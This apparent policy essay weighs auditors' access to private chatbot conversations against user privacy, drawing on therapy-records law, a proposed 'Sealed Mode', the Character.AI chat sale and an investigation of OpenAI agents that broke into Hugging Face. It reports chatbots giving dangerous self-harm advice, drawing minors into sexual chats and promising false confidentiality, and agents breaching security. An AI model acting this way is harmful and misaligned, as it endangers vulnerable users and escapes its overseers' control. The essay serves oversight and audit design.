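As the *Mills* majority noted, therapy notes can be an unreliable record of events, so they may prove little at a trial. A chat log, however, contains the chatbot's actual replies. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hide suicidal plans from their family, the log shows exactly what it said. The nearest equivalent in a trial would be a recording of the alleged assault. Weak relevance is therefore a poor reason to withhold a conversation that probably contains a harmful reply, but a good reason to withhold most of the user's other conversations, such as chats about homework. The auditor will sometimes need those too, since an earlier chat may contain warning signs that the chatbot missed, but the auditor should have to explain why.

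### A privilege or a sealed conversation

Some AI industry leaders have proposed an "AI privilege" that would keep certain sensitive conversations away from outsiders. Christakis replies in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that a developer can't credibly ask for this while it treats the same conversations as material to reuse, review or monetize.

Who holds the privilege would matter as much as how strong it is. The privilege for therapy belongs to the patient, who can waive it. If an AI privilege belonged to users, a family could still rely on a dead teenager's chats in court, and the developer couldn't object. If it belonged to developers, they could use it to hide their own mistakes. A privilege would mainly govern evidence in lawsuits, so it wouldn't necessarily stop an audit. But a legislature would have to make clear that showing a chat to an auditor does not waive the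 user's privilege, or developers would have a new reason to refuse to share chats.

A near-absolute privilege like Wisconsin's would also deprive some defendants and plaintiffs of evidence they need. Christakis's own proposal, Sealed Mode, avoids this problem because it limits what the developer does with a conversation but not what a court may order.

Sealed Mode would be a clearly labelled part of a chatbot, meant for topics such as health and wellbeing. The developer would not train its models on these conversations or use them for advertising, and would delete them quickly. A user could let the chatbot remember a health profile, but only within Sealed Mode. Staff could read a conversation only under narrow criteria, not as part of random quality checks, and the system would log each time they did. Encryption and secure hardware would make it difficult for them to break these rules. Christakis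 points to Apple and Meta, which already run AI features on servers designed so that the company can't see the content.

An obvious objection is that people would use Sealed Mode to hide abuse. Christakis answers that the chatbot could refuse unrelated requests in that mode, and that automated checks could still look for severe dangers such as imminent self-harm.

Sealed Mode would also obstruct an audit for harm, which is the harder problem. Christakis wants independent reviews of who accessed sealed conversations and an outside check that the protections work. These would show whether the developer kept its privacy promise, but not whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice. If the text is deleted within days or nobody can decrypt it, auditors will have the most difficulty checking the conversations in which bad advice matters most.

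A developer could run a classifier inside the sealed system and release only the totals, or make it easy for users to donate a conversation. It could also keep a random sample a little longer for an independent reviewer. With 10 million sealed conversations a month, sampling 1 in 10,000 would give the reviewer 1,000 a month. The developer would have to tell users about that chance on the entry screen, so the privacy promise would be slightly weaker but still true.

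### What an auditor can claim

Unlike a criminal defendant, an auditor has no right to full answer and defence, and must rely on the audit's public benefit or on a legal power such as those in the Digital Services Act. The auditor's claim to the records is therefore weaker in any single case. The best argument for access is that a dangerous fault in a chatbot with a billion users can affect far more people than one verdict. But that benefit is uncertain, because an audit may find nothing or the developer may ignore its findings.

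Trials and audits also differ in who is disadvantaged when records are withheld. When a judge withholds therapy notes, the accused is disadvantaged, because the jury can't treat the missing notes as evidence of innocence. Auditors, however, can count a developer's refusal against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors get deep access to AI developers' non-public information, and it includes the facilitation of self-harm among the risks to examine. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the paper proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in other fields allow, which would give readers reason to doubt the company's claims.

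A refusal is easier to accept in an audit than in a trial because the auditor may draw an inference against the developer from it. That inference would be unfair, however, if an independent reviewer had withheld the conversations to protect users. In that case, the auditor should report the question as unanswered without counting it against the developer.

Like the EU's vetted researchers, an auditor has little reason to discredit the people in the records, but may have other bad motives. A firm that depends on a developer's fees may be too lenient, and a firm that wants publicity may look for the most shocking chats. Brundage and colleagues would forbid auditors to have a direct financial stake in the company, depend heavily on one client or accept payment that varies with the result. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.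 Auditors would also have to keep the records confidential or face legal or professional penalties.

These duties would help users, but the proposal's rules on secure access are designed mainly to protect companies' trade secrets and security. Its arbitration process covers disputes between the auditor and the company, so users would need someone else to represent them, such as the independent lawyer that a court could have appointed in the New York case.

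### When the company controls the report

AI companies resist giving auditors access partly on grounds of privacy and partly to protect trade secrets, according to Goyal and colleagues. It can be hard to tell which concern explains a particular limit. The investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is a useful test because it concerned the agents' behaviour and had little to do with users' privacy.

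One of METR's three investigators worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood says the investigators' agreement with OpenAI left them unable to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Redwood also says OpenAI made redactions and gave other feedback, after which the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report.

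OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident fell outside California's narrow reporting requirement, so OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone. Its staff made time for the investigators while still working out what had happened. The investigators took no payment and thought that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable. According to the report's opening, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

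That statement is worth copying in audits that involve user records, because it tells readers whether the missing passages matter without revealing them. But OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope, excluding its safeguards even though users' privacy was hardly involved. If the investigation had relied on chats, the company could have attributed many of its limits to privacy, and readers would have had trouble telling which ones really protected users.

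A company's privacy objection can be correct even when it is self-interested. OpenAI, for example, was right that the New York chats still contained private details. An independent reviewer should therefore decide such objections, and could approve redactions that protect users. The company would have to label and justify its own redactions separately.

### Character.AI's sale and the people the shield covers

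Character.AI, which lets users chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. Forty-two attorneys general objected because the sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the attorneys general said that each chat was linked to the user's profile and that the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged. They also said the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

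The chatbots had made promises too. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Character.ai's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for handling user data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the $10 million opening bid depended on a court order to transfer users' chats without their further consent. The deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell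 Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors.

The same bidder won the auction on 1 December. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), put the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The sale now excludes minors' accounts and data, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026). The court still has to hold a hearing on the sale this month.

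Anyone who thinks the sale is acceptable for users' privacy has little reason to reject an audit on privacy grounds. The buyer would get millions of chats linked to profiles, while an auditor might read a few hundred without names. One could still argue that the sale is easier to justify, because a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors and the buyer will run the same service for which users provided their chats, whereas an auditor would be a new reader with a new purpose. The sale shows only what one failing company did, so it is weak evidence about the motives of OpenAI or Anthropic.

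Excluding minors' data protects them from the new owner, but if the company then deletes the chats, it will also destroy evidence of how its chatbots treated them. The attorneys general allege that some characters drew children into explicit sexual conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in 2025. An auditor therefore couldn't collect new examples from teenagers who still use the service.

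The crisis centre in *Carosella* made a similar mistake when it shredded notes to protect its clients. As a result, one of them lost the chance to have her case tried. Here, a court could order an independent custodian to hold the minors' chats under seal until the investigations and lawsuits are over, then delete them. This would keep the chats from the buyer and preserve the evidence, although the custodian's copy could still leak.

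### Consent and notice

An auditor can't give thousands of users the notice and hearing that a Canadian complainant gets, and some users will have died or closed their accounts. Individual notice could also harm users. If a teenager shares a tablet with her parents, they may see a notice that an auditor has selected her conversation about self-harm, which she wanted to keep private.

General notice may be an acceptable substitute for asking for consent. Respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues found it about as appropriate for a company to tell them it had collected their data as to ask for consent in advance. This is weaker support than it seems, because the scenarios didn't state whether the person had agreed when asked.

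A sentence in a privacy policy wouldn't be enough notice. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He also found that only Gemini warned users prominently in the interface that a person might read their chats. A developer could put a similar warning beside the text box, saying that independent reviewers sometimes read a small number of chats with names removed.

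Users could reasonably object that notice without a choice is not consent. The best answer is a setting that lets them exclude their chats from all future audits. People who opt out will probably differ from those who don't, so the auditor should publish how many do. An opt-out setting would still distort the results less than letting people withdraw after a harmful conversation. For teenagers, the law would have to settle whether they or their parents control the setting. A parent who turned off audits could unintentionally hide a chatbot's bad advice to their child.

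### A request for teenagers' conversations

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous replies in teenagers' long conversations about self-harm. The auditor asks for 300 such conversations from the past three months, each with more than 50 messages. A regulator has appointed an independent reviewer to decide whether to grant the request, and a lawyer represents the users.

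**Other sources.** The auditor has written 200 short and 200 long conversations in the voice of a troubled teenager. The chatbot gave a dangerous reply in two of the short ones and 14 of the long ones. These tests show that the problem exists, but not how often real teenagers encounter it. The developer's classifier has found 6,000 real conversations that fit the description, but it can't reliably tell a dangerous reply from a clumsy one. Only 12 teenagers have donated a long conversation. The users' lawyer suggests waiting for more donations, but the reviewer replies that even 300 donated chats would not be a random sample.

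The test results give the auditor specific grounds to expect dangerous replies in these conversations. Canada's threshold for ordinary records is a better model than its threshold for therapy notes, because the auditor can show that the set is likely to be relevant and is needed to answer the question, but can't predict what any particular teenager's chat contains. Under the approach in *Mills*, a reviewer who was unsure would read some of the chats before refusing access.

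Before the auditor sees any conversations, an independent reviewer reads 300 of the 6,000, drawn at random. At 20 minutes each, this takes 100 hours. Forty are about novels or school essays, and the reviewer sets them aside. In another 250, the reviewer removes names, places and unusual events. The last 10 are so distinctive that removing the identifying details would make them meaningless, so the reviewer withholds them from the auditor and labels them personally. Dropping them could bias the result, because the most detailed conversations may also be the ones where the chatbot did the most damage.

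**Conditions.** Two clinicians who work for the auditor read the 250 conversations in a secure room. They may not copy them, try to identify anyone or use them for another purpose, and the developer may not watch. As Brundage and colleagues recommend, the agreement sets penalties for breaking these rules. The agreement might not override a court order, so the clinicians record only their labels, which keeps users' words out of any notes a plaintiff later demands.

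Each chat carries a code that only the developer can match to an account. If a conversation suggests that a teenager is still in danger, the reviewer can send the code to the developer's safety team. This condition has no real equivalent in a trial, and it means the chats aren't fully anonymous. The developer should explain the exception in its notice to users, because a teenager who is helped this way may feel that the developer broke a promise.

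The clinicians and the reviewer find at least one dangerous reply in 26 of the 260 relevant conversations, or 10%. Given the sample size, the true share among the conversations that the classifier found is probably between 7% and 14%. The auditor publishes a report with these figures, the labelling instructions, how often the clinicians disagreed and a general description of what went wrong, but no quotations. The report also lists anything the auditor asked for and didn't get. The developer can correct factual errors and add a response, but can't edit the tone. If the auditor and the developer disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator decides, and the regulator receives the full report.

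Suppose a different auditor asks for every long conversation about self-harm that teenagers had in the past two years, with their account details. At the same rate, that would be about 48,000 conversations. The auditor has run no tests and says only that long conversations may conceal harm. It also wants to keep the text to develop a product that it sells to other AI companies.

The reviewer refuses the request without reading any of the records. The auditor's reason for requesting them would apply to any chatbot, just as a defence lawyer could claim that any therapy file might contain something useful. The auditor doesn't need account details to judge the chatbot's replies, and the planned product would use records of teenagers' worst moments for a purpose unrelated to the audit. The developer did nothing wrong, so nobody should draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

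The auditor's best objection is that specific requests reveal only the harms that somebody already suspects. To address this, the reviewer could read 100 randomly chosen conversations and describe any unexpected problem in general terms. If the chatbot discouraged teenagers from seeing a doctor in several of them, for example, the auditor could test for that with simulated users and return with a narrower request.
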